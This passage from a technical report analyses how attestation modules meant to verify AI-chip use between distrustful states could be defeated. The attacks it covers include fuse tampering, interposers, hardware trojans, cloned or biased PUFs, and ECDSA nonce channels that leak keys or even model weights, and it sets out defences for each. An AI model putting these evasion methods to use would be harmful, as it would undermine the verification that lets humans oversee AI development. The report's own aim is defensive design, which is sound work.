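3. If it has changed, the bit was 0. If not, it was already 1.

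At five minutes per restart, all 256 bits would take about 21 hours. AMD had designed a checksum that could have caught the altered fuses, but left it switched off.

Shen and Qin also found a faster route through a feature that AMD had never disclosed. If a certain group of fuses is not blank, the chip accepts firmware signed with the key whose digest is in those fuses, instead of AMD's key. Shen and Qin could write the digest of their own key there, sign firmware with version number 255 and receive the equivalent of the root seed.

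### Which attacks would work on a dedicated module

The memory-bus attacks depend on secrets leaving the processor. A dedicated module can keep its keys, signing nonces and all intermediate results in on-chip memory, so an interposer would capture nothing useful. This is a good reason to keep the signing code small.

| Attack | Equipment and cost | Would it work on a module that keeps its secrets on the chip? |
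|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail, WireTap and Battering RAM | Interposer, from under €50 to under $1,000 | No |
| Writing to the seed fuses (Milan) | Software and control of the server | Yes, if firmware can write to those fuses |
| Ion-beam reading of antifuses | One or two days per chip, at $200 to $600 an hour for the instrument | Yes, but it destroys the chip |
| Fault injection | Voltage, electromagnetic or laser pulses | Yes, unless the module detects the pulses or tolerates the errors |

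Fault injection means disturbing a chip at a precise moment so that it makes a mistake, such as skipping a security check. *Security through Transparency*, a paper on the RP2350 contest, reports that fault injection re-enabled debugging ports that the owner had disabled, even though the chip had countermeasures.

A module would need a permanent write lock on its seed fuses, which conflicts slightly with adding entropy after delivery. The lock must leave the field-entropy fuses open until the states have filled them, then close those too.

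Chuang and colleagues also passed NVIDIA's attestation check using an attestation from a different computer. This attack doesn't require stealing a key, so storing the key on the chip does not prevent it. The verifier has to know which module should produce the attestation, and that module has to be firmly attached to the accelerator it measures.

### Hidden read paths

All of these attackers worked from outside the supply chain. A saboteur inside it can add a way to read the key, so that the host doesn't need to mount a similar attack. The easiest place to hide this addition is in circuitry that has a legitimate purpose.

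To support encrypted disks, Caliptra 2.1 can copy the key in slot 23 of its vault to another part of the chip. CHIPS Alliance allows only the start-up code to enable this path, fixes the destination and length in advance, and prevents keys from crossing between the slots reserved for disk encryption and the rest. But the wires out of the vault exist, so a dishonest designer would only have to weaken one of these checks to leak a key. An attestation module doesn't encrypt disks, so the states should remove the whole path instead of trusting the checks.

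Scan chains are harder to remove. They connect a chip's registers in a line so that the factory can shift out their contents and look for defects. Caliptra clears its cryptographic engines and replaces its secrets when it enters scan mode. If the vault's registers are in the chain, a trojan that blocks the erase signal, perhaps through a change in doping, lets the test equipment read the keys. Inspectors can test for this by loading a known key, switching to scan mode and checking that no trace of it remains.

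That test fails if the trojan waits for a trigger. A secret 64-bit pattern might open a debug lock without erasing anything. Even at a billion attempts per second, inspectors would need almost 600 years to try every pattern. The host can send the pattern through any input it controls, and a verifier could hide it in a challenge, because challenges are supposed to look random. Having both states contribute to each challenge would prevent the verifier from doing this. But the trojan needs roughly a hundred gates to compare 64 bits, and imaging has a good chance of finding that many.

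Yang, Hicks and colleagues showed in *A2* (2016) that a trigger can be much smaller. They added a capacitor that takes a little charge from a nearby wire each time the wire switches between 0 and 1. The charge leaks away, so occasional switching has no effect. If an attacker's program makes the wire switch rapidly for long enough, the capacitor's voltage passes a threshold and forces one register bit to a chosen value. In the processor they built, this bit controlled whether a program had full privileges. The trojan can be as small as a single gate, and a factory can add it to a finished layout without the designer's help. Functional tests are unlikely to set it off because ordinary programs don't switch the wire fast enough.

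In an attestation module, the wire might be one that switches only when a request is malformed. A dishonest host could send thousands of malformed requests in a row, which an honest host would never do. The saboteur would do better to target a bit that controls the path out of the vault than one that forces Caliptra into debug mode, because debug mode would also set off the erasure.

AMD's Milan chips had an undisclosed way to replace the trusted key and lacked a write lock. These flaws had much the same effect as a planted read path, though nothing in Shen and Qin's account suggests that AMD introduced them on purpose.

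### One key per chip, or one for all

A stolen key is more useful to an attacker when more chips share it. Zonenberg and colleagues consider giving each device its own key a more effective protection than encrypting the fuses. In Secret Network, a blockchain service, all the machines that validate transactions share one master key. Chuang and colleagues exposed the entire network's confidential data by breaking into one of these machines.

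Suppose a state has 10,000 modules and reads their antifuses with an ion beam. If they all share one attestation key, the state can take one chip apart and forge attestations for the other 9,999. If each module has its own key, the state needs one or two days per chip, so reading all 10,000 would take 27 to 55 years on one instrument, or about 7 to 13 months on 50.

But if the module is part of the accelerator chip, reading the key also destroys the accelerator. The host can then forge reports only for a processor that no longer works, which hides nothing. If the chips share a key, the host can destroy one chip to read it and forge reports for the accelerators it wants to hide, which stay intact. So when the module and the accelerator are on the same piece of silicon, per-chip keys do much more than multiply the cost of the attack. If the module is a separate chip, the host can dismantle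 it, keep the accelerator running and have a server answer in the module's place. Petrie and Aarne also note that hardware added after manufacture may be easier to separate from the accelerator.

Destroying a module to extract its key also leaves evidence, unlike copying the key at the factory. An inspector will find the module missing or unable to respond. Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure is enough to verify past use, since nobody could tamper with many devices unnoticed. For promises about future use, they want an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator before an attacker can reach the keys.

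Keys unique to each chip help much less when extraction is cheap and leaves the chip working. A host with 10,000 Milan servers could run the bit-by-bit attack on all of them in parallel and extract every seed in about a day. This attack overwrites each seed, so an inspector could notice that the chips no longer answer with their registered keys. The version that replaces AMD's public key leaves the seed intact, so the chip can keep answering correctly.

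If the factory puts a trojan in its masks, every chip made from them has the same trojan, triggered by the same pattern or the same sequence of requests. Anyone who knows the trigger can collect each module's unique key at almost no cost per chip.

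## Can a physically unclonable function replace a stored key?

Fuses keep their contents when the power is off, so a laboratory that has the module has unlimited time to read them. A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit whose output depends on tiny differences between chips made from the same masks. The chip uses this output to regenerate the secret at each start instead of storing it. In an attestation module, a PUF would replace the fuses that hold the device secret, but the module would still need the circuits that derive keys from the secret and sign with them.

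### How the circuits work

The most widely available PUFs use SRAM, the ordinary memory found in nearly every digital chip, according to *Using Preformed Resistive Random Access Memory* (2025). Each SRAM cell contains a pair of inverters like the one in Intel's entropy source, and has no defined value when the power comes on. The inverters are never perfectly matched, so most cells settle to the same value at nearly every start. That value varies from cell to cell and from chip to chip. A PUF relies on this mismatch, so the noise that decides the outcome in Intel's entropy source only causes errors in a PUF.

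Other PUFs measure delays. A ring-oscillator PUF contains pairs of identical loops of gates and outputs one bit per pair, depending on which loop runs faster.

In an arbiter PUF, two copies of a signal enter a chain of stages at the same moment, and one input bit per stage determines whether they go straight on or swap paths. A latch at the end, the arbiter, outputs a bit that records which signal arrived first. The two paths have the same layout, so the result depends on small manufacturing differences in the gates. With 64 stages there are 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, each with a one-bit response.

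### Few responses or many

Herder, Yu and colleagues distinguish "weak" from "strong" PUFs in *Physical Unclonable Functions and Applications*. The labels refer to the number of responses, not the level of security. A weak PUF has only a few, and an SRAM PUF has just one, which appears when the power comes on. Anyone who learns that response can imitate the chip, so the chip must keep it inside and turn it into a key there. A strong PUF, such as the arbiter PUF, has so many responses that nobody could record them all in a reasonable time, so the chip can reveal some of them.

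A strong PUF could answer a verifier's challenge without a signing circuit. The verifier would record the responses to a secret list of inputs before delivery and later send one of those inputs as the challenge. Tobisch and colleagues did this with radio waves in a container, and the drawback is the same: a correct response proves nothing to a third party. The response also identifies only the chip and does not cover a measurement of the software, because the verifier cannot record responses for measurements it has not yet seen.

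Strong PUFs have a worse problem, which is that many of them are predictable. Fei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks*, give the mathematics for the arbiter PUF. Let the input bit *c*ᵢ be +1 if the signals go straight through stage *i* and −1 if they swap. Stage *i* contributes a small delay difference *w*ᵢ, and each swap from that stage on reverses its sign. The response of an *N*-stage PUF is

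*r* = sign(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*_N *x*_N), where *x*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ × *c*ᵢ₊₁ × … × *c*_N

An attacker can compute every *x*ᵢ from the input, so 64 unknown numbers determine all 2⁶⁴ responses. The attacker can estimate those numbers from a sample of inputs and responses using logistic regression, a standard statistical method. In one test that Edmonds and Tehranipoor review, the resulting model predicted 99% of the responses of a 64-bit arbiter PUF.

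Designers have tried more complicated races, such as the Interpose PUF, which combines two groups of arbiter PUFs. It appeared in 2018, and attackers had broken it by 2020. Edmonds and Tehranipoor report that a neural network succeeded at least 88% of the time on several versions. Another design, from 2020, went unbroken until 2024. Fei and colleagues point out that such designs often pass the usual tests of randomness shortly before somebody models them. They propose calculating how well any attacker could predict new responses from a given number of old ones, instead of trying one learning algorithm after another. *Physical Time-Lock Puzzles* (2026) still describes many silicon PUFs as vulnerable to modelling and cloning.

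This kind of attack doesn't work on SRAM, because each cell settles almost independently of its neighbours. An attestation module should therefore derive a key from a weak PUF and sign with an ordinary signature scheme.

### Correcting errors in public

Some SRAM cells take different values from one power-up to the next, but every bit of a key must be correct. The chip corrects the errors with helper data, which it must store but need not keep secret. *Efficient Fuzzy Extraction of PUF-Induced Secrets* (Delvaux, Gu and colleagues, 2016) describes the standard method. It uses an error-correcting code, which is a set of bit strings (codewords), any two of which differ in many positions.

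1. At enrolment, the chip reads its response *x*, picks a random codeword *w* and publishes the helper data *p* = *x* ⊕ *w*.
2. At a later start, it reads a slightly different response *x*′ and computes *x*′ ⊕ *p*. The result is *w* with a few wrong bits.
3. It finds the nearest codeword, which is *w* as long as there are not too many errors.
4. It computes *x* = *p* ⊕ *w* and hashes *x* to get the key.

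For example, a code might have two codewords, 000 and 111. If the response is 101 and the chip picks 111, the helper data is 101 ⊕ 111 = 010. If the chip later reads 100, it computes 100 ⊕ 010 = 110, corrects this to 111, and recovers the original response, 111 ⊕ 010 = 101.

The helper data does leak something. Anyone who sees 010 can work out that the response is either 010 or 101, when there used to be eight possibilities. Three bits of uncertainty have shrunk to one. In general, a code that turns *k* bits into codewords of *n* bits reveals at most *n* − *k* bits:

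remaining min-entropy ≥ min-entropy of the response − (*n* − *k*)

A realistic code has 255-bit codewords that carry 87 bits each and can correct 26 errors, or about 10% of the cells. The helper data for each block may reveal 255 − 87 = 168 bits. If each cell has 0.8 bits of min-entropy, the block starts with 204 bits of min-entropy and keeps at least 36. Eight blocks give 288 bits, enough for a 256-bit key.

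| Min-entropy per cell | Bits in a block of 255 cells | Bits guaranteed after helper data | Blocks for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 255 | 87 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 204 | 36 | 8 |
| 0.75 | 191 | 23 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 178 | 10 | 25 |
| 0.65 | 166 | None | No number is enough |

These figures assume that the blocks are independent. Even 25 blocks take up less than a kilobyte of SRAM, but adding more doesn't preserve the guarantee below about 0.66 bits per cell. Real memory can come close to that threshold. *PUF for the Commons* (2023) reports SRAM in which 59.6% of the cells came up as 1, which corresponds to about 0.75 bits per cell.

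The bound is too pessimistic for cells that are only biased towards 1. Delvaux and colleagues derived tighter bounds, because the bias already lets an attacker guess part of what the helper data reveals. By their method, a block with 0.65 bits of entropy per cell would keep roughly 34 bits if the only flaw were an equal bias in every cell.

Choosing more stable cells also helps. *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (2025) uses only highly stable cells, so its code needs to correct only one error. A one-error code with 255-bit codewords reveals at most 8 bits, compared with 168 in the example. The drawback is that if the memory as a whole leans towards 1, the most stable cells will probably lean further.

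### What a thief has to do

A PUF protects a secret better than fuses do if someone steals a module and takes it apart. An attacker using the ion beam that reads antifuses would find no stored bits, because the secret exists in digital form only while the chip is running.

A running chip is easier to read. In *Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions*, Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues show a laser image of the memory in a microcontroller with 180 nm features, from which an attacker can recover the complete PUF response. To reach the cells, an attacker can grind away up to 99% of the chip's thickness without changing the response. An attacker can also bypass the PUF by probing the registers that hold the key once it has been derived, so the PUF is little more than obfuscation against a well-equipped laboratory.

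The same group, Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2013), made a physical copy of an SRAM PUF by altering a second chip with a focused ion beam until its response was identical to the first chip's. They concluded that SRAM is not well suited to use as a PUF. According to the slides *Invasive PUF Analysis* (Nedospasov, Helfmeier and colleagues, 2013), they trimmed individual transistors in the second chip, and its memory still worked normally. This undermines the word "unclonable", but a forger of attestations would not need a physical copy. Anyone who has read the response and has the helper data can compute the key on an ordinary computer.

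A host might also get the response by tampering with the helper data. Suppose the helper data includes a list of which cells to use, and the host can edit it. The host flips other helper bits until the decoder is close to its limit of 26 errors, then swaps two cells in the list. If the cells have different values, the swap adds two errors, so decoding fails and the module's key changes; otherwise the swap has no effect. For a block of 255 cells, 254 such comparisons leave only two candidates, the true response and the same response with every bit flipped. The host would have to repeat each comparison several times because of noise, but it has years to do so. A simple defense is to burn a digest of the helper data into fuses, lock them, and design the module not to start if the digest doesn't match. This works even if the host can read the fuses, because the digest isn't secret.

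Enrolling the same cells repeatedly is risky too, because each enrolment publishes new helper data, and several sets together can reveal more than a single set does. Delvaux and colleagues found that the reverse fuzzy extractor, a scheme meant to allow repeated enrolment, loses secrecy with repetition. The PUF-based processor by Lebedev and colleagues uses a fuse so that it can be provisioned only once. Two states therefore could not test such a module by re-keying it many times and checking that the key changes.

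### What the maker can do

A dishonest manufacturer has at least four ways around a PUF, even though no manufacturer can choose the natural mismatch in thousands of memory cells.

*Building Secure SRAM PUF Key Generators on Resource Constrained Devices* (2019) describes a scheme in which a server computes the helper data at enrolment, so the server has to receive the PUF's response. Whoever runs the server can keep a copy, just as a factory can keep a seed it injects. The module should compute the helper data itself and export only that and the public key, as the chip in Lebedev and colleagues' design does.

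**Rigging the random numbers.** A trojan in the random number generator may expose even a working PUF, because *p* is public and anyone who can predict the codeword *w* can compute the response as *p* ⊕ *w*. Lebedev and colleagues' design depends on the generator even more, because the device secret is itself a 128-bit random number. The PUF, with 256 or 512 pairs of ring oscillators, only masks that number in the helper data. States could avoid this risk with a scheme that instead publishes parity checks of the response, which needs no random numbers.

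**Biasing the cells.** If the share of cells that come up as 1 rises from 57% to 64%, the min-entropy drops from 0.8 to 0.65 bits per cell and the simple bound guarantees nothing. A dishonest maker could do more damage by fixing particular cells, for instance by changing their doping. The example uses a BCH code, a common type, and any 87 neighbouring bits of its codewords determine the other 168. A maker who has fixed 87 neighbouring cells in each block can XOR their values with the helper data to get 87 bits of *w*, and from those the whole of *w* and *x*. The tighter bounds don't cover this attack, because they assume that every cell has the same bias. Inspectors could detect it by reading the raw responses of a few chips and then scrapping them, because the fixed cells would match on every chip.

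Rührmair and van Dijk, in *PUFs in Security Protocols* (2013), call a device a "bad PUF" if it looks normal from outside but has hidden properties that allow cheating. Their simplest example replaces the physical circuit with a keyed pseudorandom function whose seed the maker keeps. For an SRAM PUF, the replacement circuit could feed the chip's serial number to the function and add a little artificial noise. Every chip would then give a different response, with no suspicious cells in common, but the maker could recompute all of them, as with keys derived from a master key, which a PUF is supposed to make impossible.

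Rührmair and van Dijk also describe PUFs that record every input and release the list when given a secret input, and PUFs that transmit their responses by radio. They doubt that certification would solve the problem. A trusted authority could list some correct responses for each PUF, but this would not reveal a recording circuit that leaves the responses unchanged. An efficient way to certify that a PUF was free of tampering could also be used on a module with an ordinary stored key, which would make the PUF unnecessary. Rührmair's *On the Security of PUF Protocols under Bad PUFs and PUFs-inside-PUFs Attacks* extends the threat to include attackers who modify PUFs or put one inside another.

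*TroPUF* (Marcarelli and Rezaei, 2026) supports these doubts with a simulation of trojans with three kinds of trigger in four delay-based designs. In the arbiter PUF, 48.9% of the bits differed between chips, close to the ideal of 50%, and a dormant trojan left that figure unchanged. Triggering one cut it to about 1%. A machine-learning model's accuracy in predicting responses rose from 49.3% to over 99%, because the output had become constant or kept repeating one stored response. The 49.3% shows that the simulation did not reproduce real delays, since an arbiter PUF on real silicon is easy to predict even without a trojan. The result still shows that the standard quality tests measure the wrong thing if the maker is the adversary.

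In a module that derives its key from a PUF, the trigger's effect would depend on when it fires. If it fires before enrolment, the module registers a key the maker can compute. If it fires afterwards, the module loses its registered key and can no longer attest.

#### Does a PUF remove trust in the maker?

Rührmair and van Dijk thought their attacks affected PUFs less when used for internal key storage than when used in more elaborate protocols. That is reasonable for a company that trusts its chip supplier and worries about thieves, but not for two states that distrust the maker. A maker who installed a fake PUF would know the device secret and could use it to forge attestations.

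A PUF makes one kind of cheating easier to detect. A factory that injects seeds derived from a master key leaves no physical trace, whereas a fake PUF needs altered circuitry that inspectors might find by imaging. The alteration could be small, since the module already contains a hash engine that could serve as the keyed function. But a seed that the chip draws from its own noise circuit has the same advantage, and the states would need to inspect that circuit in much the same way. A PUF therefore protects mainly against later theft of the key. It does not stop a maker from certifying a key that belongs to no chip.

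The states could combine the two approaches by hashing the PUF's key together with a secret seed from each state, stored in fuses. Recovering the combined key would then require both the PUF's response, which the maker may be able to compute, and the seeds, which a thief could read with an ion beam. A host working with the maker could obtain both, but reading the fuses would destroy the chip.

### Putting the PUF in the enclosure

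SRAM PUFs are easy to attack partly because they are so reliable. Manufacturers want a response that survives heat and changes in voltage, but Helfmeier and colleagues argue that a circuit this stable also keeps working when an attacker grinds down the chip. They contrast SRAM PUFs with a PUF that measures a protective coating, where cutting through the coating would change the response.

Petrie and Aarne suggest something similar for flexHEG on a larger scale. A conductive mesh runs through the wall of the enclosure, and the module derives its key from the mesh's electrical properties. Drilling through the wall changes these properties, so the module can no longer regenerate the key and cannot sign attestations or decrypt its data. This design needs no battery, unlike sensors that must stay on to detect a break-in. An enclosure around both the module and the accelerator would also make them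 much harder to separate.

Measuring the wall and deriving the key might take seconds, and an attack could be over much sooner, so Petrie and Aarne would add active sensors that respond within milliseconds. They also note that the key passes through wires and registers, where a laser or a fine probe could read it. Ideally, nobody could reach those wires without first breaking the mesh. Losing the key does not by itself stop the accelerator from working. The designers could change that by encrypting firmware the accelerator needs, but one leaked copy of that firmware would unlock every device.

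Error correction can also hide tampering. A code that repairs 26 wrong bits in 255 does so whether noise or a drill caused them, so a hole that changes less than a tenth of the measurements would leave the key intact. Designers can make the code correct fewer errors, but then a temperature change may make the key unrecoverable, and an AI chip can give off up to 1,200 watts inside the enclosure. They would need a mesh that responds much more strongly to a small hole than to years of heating and cooling.

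Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat today's best enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate. That cost matters more than whether a break-in is possible, because a host would have to open many enclosures to hide a large training run.

The enclosure's maker could also cheat by having the module derive its key from a hidden constant instead of the wall. Inspectors can test for this by drilling into randomly chosen finished modules and checking that the keys disappear, which is a more direct test than they can perform on a PUF inside a chip. This does not rule out a copy of the key, because anyone who measures the mesh before the enclosure is sealed may be able to compute what the module will derive from it. If each bloc built the enclosures for the other's chips, as Aarne and Petrie consider, the verifier's side could forge evidence against the host. The module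 should therefore derive its key by hashing the value it gets from the wall with a secret that the enclosure's builder never has.

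## Can valid signatures leak the key?

A trojan can hide a module's key in the module's signatures, so the key can leak even if nobody has copied it, guessed it or read it out of the silicon. ECDSA, the signature scheme in NVIDIA's servers and one of the two in Caliptra, makes this easy because each signature depends on a secret number, the signing nonce, and nobody outside the chip can see how the chip generates it.

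### The signing equation

ECDSA uses a public point *G* on an elliptic curve. Keys and nonces are whole numbers modulo *n*, which means that only the remainder after division by *n* counts. On the usual curve, *n* is a prime of 256 bits. The private key is a number *d*, and the public key is the point *Q* = *dG*. To sign a message with digest *h*, the module does the following:

1. It picks a nonce *k* between 1 and *n* − 1.
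2. It computes the point *kG* and takes the *x*-coordinate, modulo *n*, as *r*.
3. It computes *s* = (*h* + *r*·*d*)/*k* mod *n*.

The signature is the pair (*r*, *s*). Dividing by *k* here means finding the number that gives the right result when multiplied by *k*. Rearranging the equation gives

*d* = (*s*·*k* − *h*)/*r* mod *n*

Everything on the right except *k* is public, so anyone who learns the nonce behind a single signature has the private key.

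For example, with small numbers, let *n* = 23, *d* = 7, *k* = 5 and *h* = 10, and suppose *r* comes out as 4. Then *h* + *r*·*d* = 38, which is 15 modulo 23, and 15/5 gives *s* = 3. Someone who knows *k* can recover *d* by computing 3·5 − 10 = 5 and then 5/4, which is 7 modulo 23 because 4·7 = 28 leaves a remainder of 5.

Using a nonce twice is just as bad. Both signatures then have the same *r*, so anyone can spot the reuse, and subtracting one equation from the other gives *k* = (*h*₁ − *h*₂)/(*s*₁ − *s*₂). If the toy module signs a second digest, 17, with the same nonce, it gets *s* = 9. The attacker computes *k* = (10 − 17)/(3 − 9) = 7/6, which is 5 modulo 23.

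Even a slight bias in the nonces is enough to leak the key. Suppose the attacker knows only that the toy module's nonces never exceed 5. The first signature then leaves five possible keys: 4, 7, 12, 17 and 22. Another signature, with *h* = 2, *r* = 9 and *s* = 14, leaves 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. Only 7 is on both lists, so it is the key. A 256-bit key has too many candidates to list, but lattice reduction finds the key without listing them. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, notes that a small number of nonce bits from several signatures is enough. If the attacker knows eight bits of each nonce, for example, pinning down a 256-bit key takes at least 32 signatures.

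### Why every signature still verifies

The verifier computes (*h*/*s*)*G* + (*r*/*s*)*Q*, which equals ((*h* + *r*·*d*)/*s*)*G* = *kG* because *Q* = *dG*. It accepts the signature if the *x*-coordinate of that point is *r*. Any *k* passes this check, so each message has about 2²⁵⁶ valid signatures, and a trojan can choose whichever one its maker wants.

The simplest trojan computes *k* = HMAC(*M*, *h*), where *M* is a secret constant that the maker keeps. The maker reads *h* from the attestation, computes *k* and recovers the key from one signature. The nonces don't repeat, because each attestation contains a fresh challenge. A verifier who has only the signatures can't detect the leak, because the verifier sees only *kG*, and even the nonces themselves would look random to an outsider who can't break HMAC.

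The states should still check their records for repeated values of *r* and run the known lattice attacks on each module's signatures. If an attack recovers the key, the nonces were biased. These checks would catch accidents and careless sabotage, but not a trojan that uses HMAC.

### A channel discovered in arms control

Cryptographers first studied this problem because of a treaty. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) reports that in 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. This required signed messages that the Soviets could check and the Americans could not forge.

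ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) describes the plan, in which trucks would keep moving 100 missiles among the silos and a sealed unit in each silo would report whether the silo held a missile. The Soviets would supply the unit's cryptographic module. Simmons, who worked at Sandia, realised that the module could hide extra information in its authenticated replies. Ten hidden bits, which can distinguish 1,024 silos, would have been enough to identify a silo. The US National Security Agency thought the trick would be easy to prevent in practice, and the plan was eventually dropped because of its cost. According to ScienceBlogs, a reader doubted that Simmons remembered the right missile and treaty terms, but this doesn't affect the cryptography.

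In this report's terms, the United States was the host, and the maker and the verifier were on the same side. Simmons called such a hidden path a subliminal channel. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons 1985) gives a one-bit example. The host receives a key that decrypts every message, so it can check that nothing extra is inside. But the sender secretly has two encryption keys, and both produce ciphertexts that decrypt to the same text. The host sees the agreed message, while the receiver also gets one extra bit by noting which key the sender used.

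Digital signatures have much more room for hidden data. In the ElGamal scheme, an ancestor of ECDSA, Simmons replaced the random number with the hidden message. This also works in ECDSA, because a receiver who knows the private key *d* can compute the nonce *k* = (*h* + *r*·*d*)/*s* from any signature. Once a verifier has the key, a trojan can encrypt almost 256 bits of stolen data and use the result as the next nonce.

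At one attestation a minute, a module could leak about 17 megabytes a year this way, and 10,000 modules could leak about 168 gigabytes. That is enough for an AI model with 168 billion parameters at one byte each. The trojan would need access to the model, which it might have if the module is inside a flexHEG guarantee processor. The host could limit the leak by allowing fewer attestations, but it couldn't find the stolen data by examining them.

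### A leak that only the planter can read

The HMAC trojan puts the maker's secret *M* in every chip, so a state that takes one chip apart and finds *M* can also read the keys of all the others. In the 1990s, Young and Yung avoided this problem with a trojan that contains only the planter's public key, and they called the field kleptography. *The Prevalence of Kleptographic Attacks on Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems* shows how their trojan can leak a private key through two signatures in DSA, the older scheme on which ECDSA is based.

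In a simplified version for ECDSA, the planter keeps a private number *X* and puts the point *Y* = *XG* in the chip.

1. For the first signature, the trojan picks an honest random nonce *k*₁ and remembers it.
2. For the second, it computes the point *Z* = *k*₁*Y* and uses *k*₂ = H(*Z*) as the nonce.
3. The planter recovers the point *k*₁*G* from the first signature, as any verifier does, and multiplies it by *X*. The result is *X*(*k*₁*G*) = *k*₁(*XG*) = *k*₁*Y* = *Z*.
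4. The planter hashes *Z* to get *k*₂ and computes *d* from the second signature.

Anyone else would have to compute *k*₁*Y* from *Y* and *k*₁*G* alone, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. Someone who dismantled a chip could find *Y* and prove that the trojan exists, but still could not read leaks from other chips or tell who holds *X*.

Someone who knows the private key can recover both nonces and, having found *Y*, check whether one was derived from the other. Young and Yung make this harder by adding secret constants and a keyed hash, so that even the key's owner can't detect anything unusual without reverse-engineering the device. Nobody is supposed to know an attestation module's private key, so nobody can run this check on a module in service.

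This trojan takes more than a change in doping. It has to store *Y*, retain *k*₁, and include extra control logic, although it can use the signing engine for the multiplication. Imaging might find the additions. If the signing code is in firmware, a saboteur can add the same steps without changing the silicon.

### Leaking one bit at a time

More recent papers call these algorithm-substitution attacks, because the saboteur replaces the promised algorithm with one whose output looks the same. *Subversion-Resilient Signatures* (Ateniese, Magri and Venturi, 2015) examines how little randomness in a signature scheme is enough for a trojan to exploit.

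One of the attacks works on signature schemes that use plenty of randomness, such as ECDSA. The trojan generates a signature, applies a secret keyed function to it and a counter, and compares the one-bit output with the next bit of the private key. If the bits differ, it generates another signature with a new nonce. Finding a match takes two attempts on average. Whoever planted the trojan applies the same function to each signature to recover one bit of the private key.

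Another attack needs only one random bit per signature, provided anyone can compute that bit from the signature. The trojan has a secret random string as long as the private key. For each signature, it sets the "random" bit to the next key bit XORed with the next bit of the string. Because the string is random, the resulting bits are too, so the signatures have exactly the same distribution as honest ones. Even someone who knows the private key can't detect the attack from the signatures.

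| How the trojan chooses the randomness | Signatures needed for a 256-bit key | Time at one attestation a minute | Who can read the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMAC of the message under a secret in the chip | 1 | 1 minute | The planter, and anyone who extracts the secret |
| Hash of a point computed with the planter's public key | 2 | 2 minutes | The planter |
| One chosen bit per signature | 256 | About 4 hours | The planter, and anyone who extracts the secret |

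Replacing the attestation key every month would therefore do little to stop any of these attacks.

### Do deterministic signatures help?

One remedy is to remove the random choice. In deterministic ECDSA, which Caliptra uses, the module derives *k* from the private key and the message. This makes accidental leaks less likely, because a weak or overheated random number generator can't expose the key through its nonces.

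Deriving the nonce deterministically does much less against a dishonest maker. Recomputing the correct nonce requires *d*, so nobody outside the module can check that it follows the rule. Having the module sign the same message twice isn't a sufficient test either, because a trojan that computes *k* = HMAC(*M*, *h*) returns the same signature both times, just as an honest module does. Ateniese and colleagues point out that their attacks extend to some deterministic schemes of this type.

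The repeat test catches a trojan that uses a counter, since the second signature would leak a different bit and so would usually differ from the first. However, Ateniese and colleagues describe a version with no counter, where the message determines which key bit to leak. A verifier working with the maker could choose its challenges to collect the bits in order.

Giving the checker a copy of the secret would make the rule enforceable. Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues consider this in *True2F* (2018) for the small USB tokens people use to log in to websites. The user would load the same seed into the token and the browser, so the browser could predict everything the token should send. They reject the idea because anyone who broke into the browser would get the token's keys. Under a treaty, the verifier could also forge signatures, as with a shared key.

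Two weaker checks are possible:

- Inspectors can load known keys into sample modules and compare every signature with the correct one, bit for bit. A trojan that waits for a trigger would pass.
- A module can publish its private key when it retires. Anyone can then recompute the nonces of all its recorded signatures. The states would have to fix the record beforehand, because the published key lets anyone forge more. This check finds a leak only after the damage, and it misses any signatures that the host requested and never passed on.

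### One valid signature per message

A better approach is a scheme in which each message has exactly one valid signature, such as RSA with a full-domain hash. The message's digest *h* and the signature σ are both numbers between 0 and *N* − 1, and the verifier checks that σ^*e* = *h* mod *N*, where *N* and *e* form the public key. With *N* = 33, *e* = 3 and *h* = 2, the only valid signature is 29, because none of the other 32 possible values leaves a remainder of 2 when cubed and divided by 33. In their slides, Dauterman and colleagues give BLS, a scheme based on elliptic curves, as another example, and note that ECDSA signatures are not unique.

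Uniqueness is stronger than determinism. A deterministic signer is supposed to produce only one of the many valid signatures for a message, and outsiders have to trust that it does. In a unique scheme, each message has only one valid signature under a given key, so the verifier's ordinary check rejects any other output.

Ateniese and colleagues prove that if the scheme is unique and everything the altered signer outputs passes verification, nobody can distinguish its signatures from honest ones, except with negligible probability. The honest signature and the altered signer's signature are both valid, and only one valid signature exists for each message, so the two must be the same. The signatures therefore contain nothing that an honest module would not have sent.

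The theorem requires the key to come from an honest generator, since a maker who can already compute the key needs no leak. It also requires the output to verify for every possible message, which rules out a trojan that signs correctly until it receives one secret message and then outputs the key. The guarantee covers only the content of the signatures, not their timing or the chip's power use.

Even extensive random testing is unlikely to find that secret message. Ateniese and colleagues therefore also prove a result under a weaker condition, which allows the output to fail verification for a negligible fraction of messages. Unique signatures are still secure under this condition if the messages are random, but not if the attacker can choose them. Attested messages fall between these two cases because the verifier chooses the challenge and the host influences the measurement. If both states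 contributed to each challenge, the messages would be closer to random.

The host gains more from unique signatures than the verifier does. The host can put a simple checker on the wire that leaves the building and block anything that isn't a valid signature on the agreed message. It can build the checker because checking requires only public information. With ECDSA, the same checker would let through all the leaks in the table.

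A host working with the module's maker can send the trigger, read the key off the wire and forward nothing to the verifier. To prevent this, the verifier would need its own checker between the module and the host, inside the sealed enclosure. If the signature scheme is unique, meaning each message has only one valid signature, the trojan has to send something invalid to leak the key this way, which the checker could catch. With a randomised scheme, the checker has to take part in signing, as some joint protocols allow.

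### Timing and refusals

A trojan can also send information through the timing of its answers, for example by replying after 10 milliseconds for a 0 and 11 for a 1. Dauterman and colleagues leave timing channels out of their security definition. The host can close this channel fairly easily by holding each attestation and releasing it at a fixed time, as long as the verifier's deadline allows for the delay. Holding attestations protects the host's data, but a host working with the maker can still measure the module's timing.

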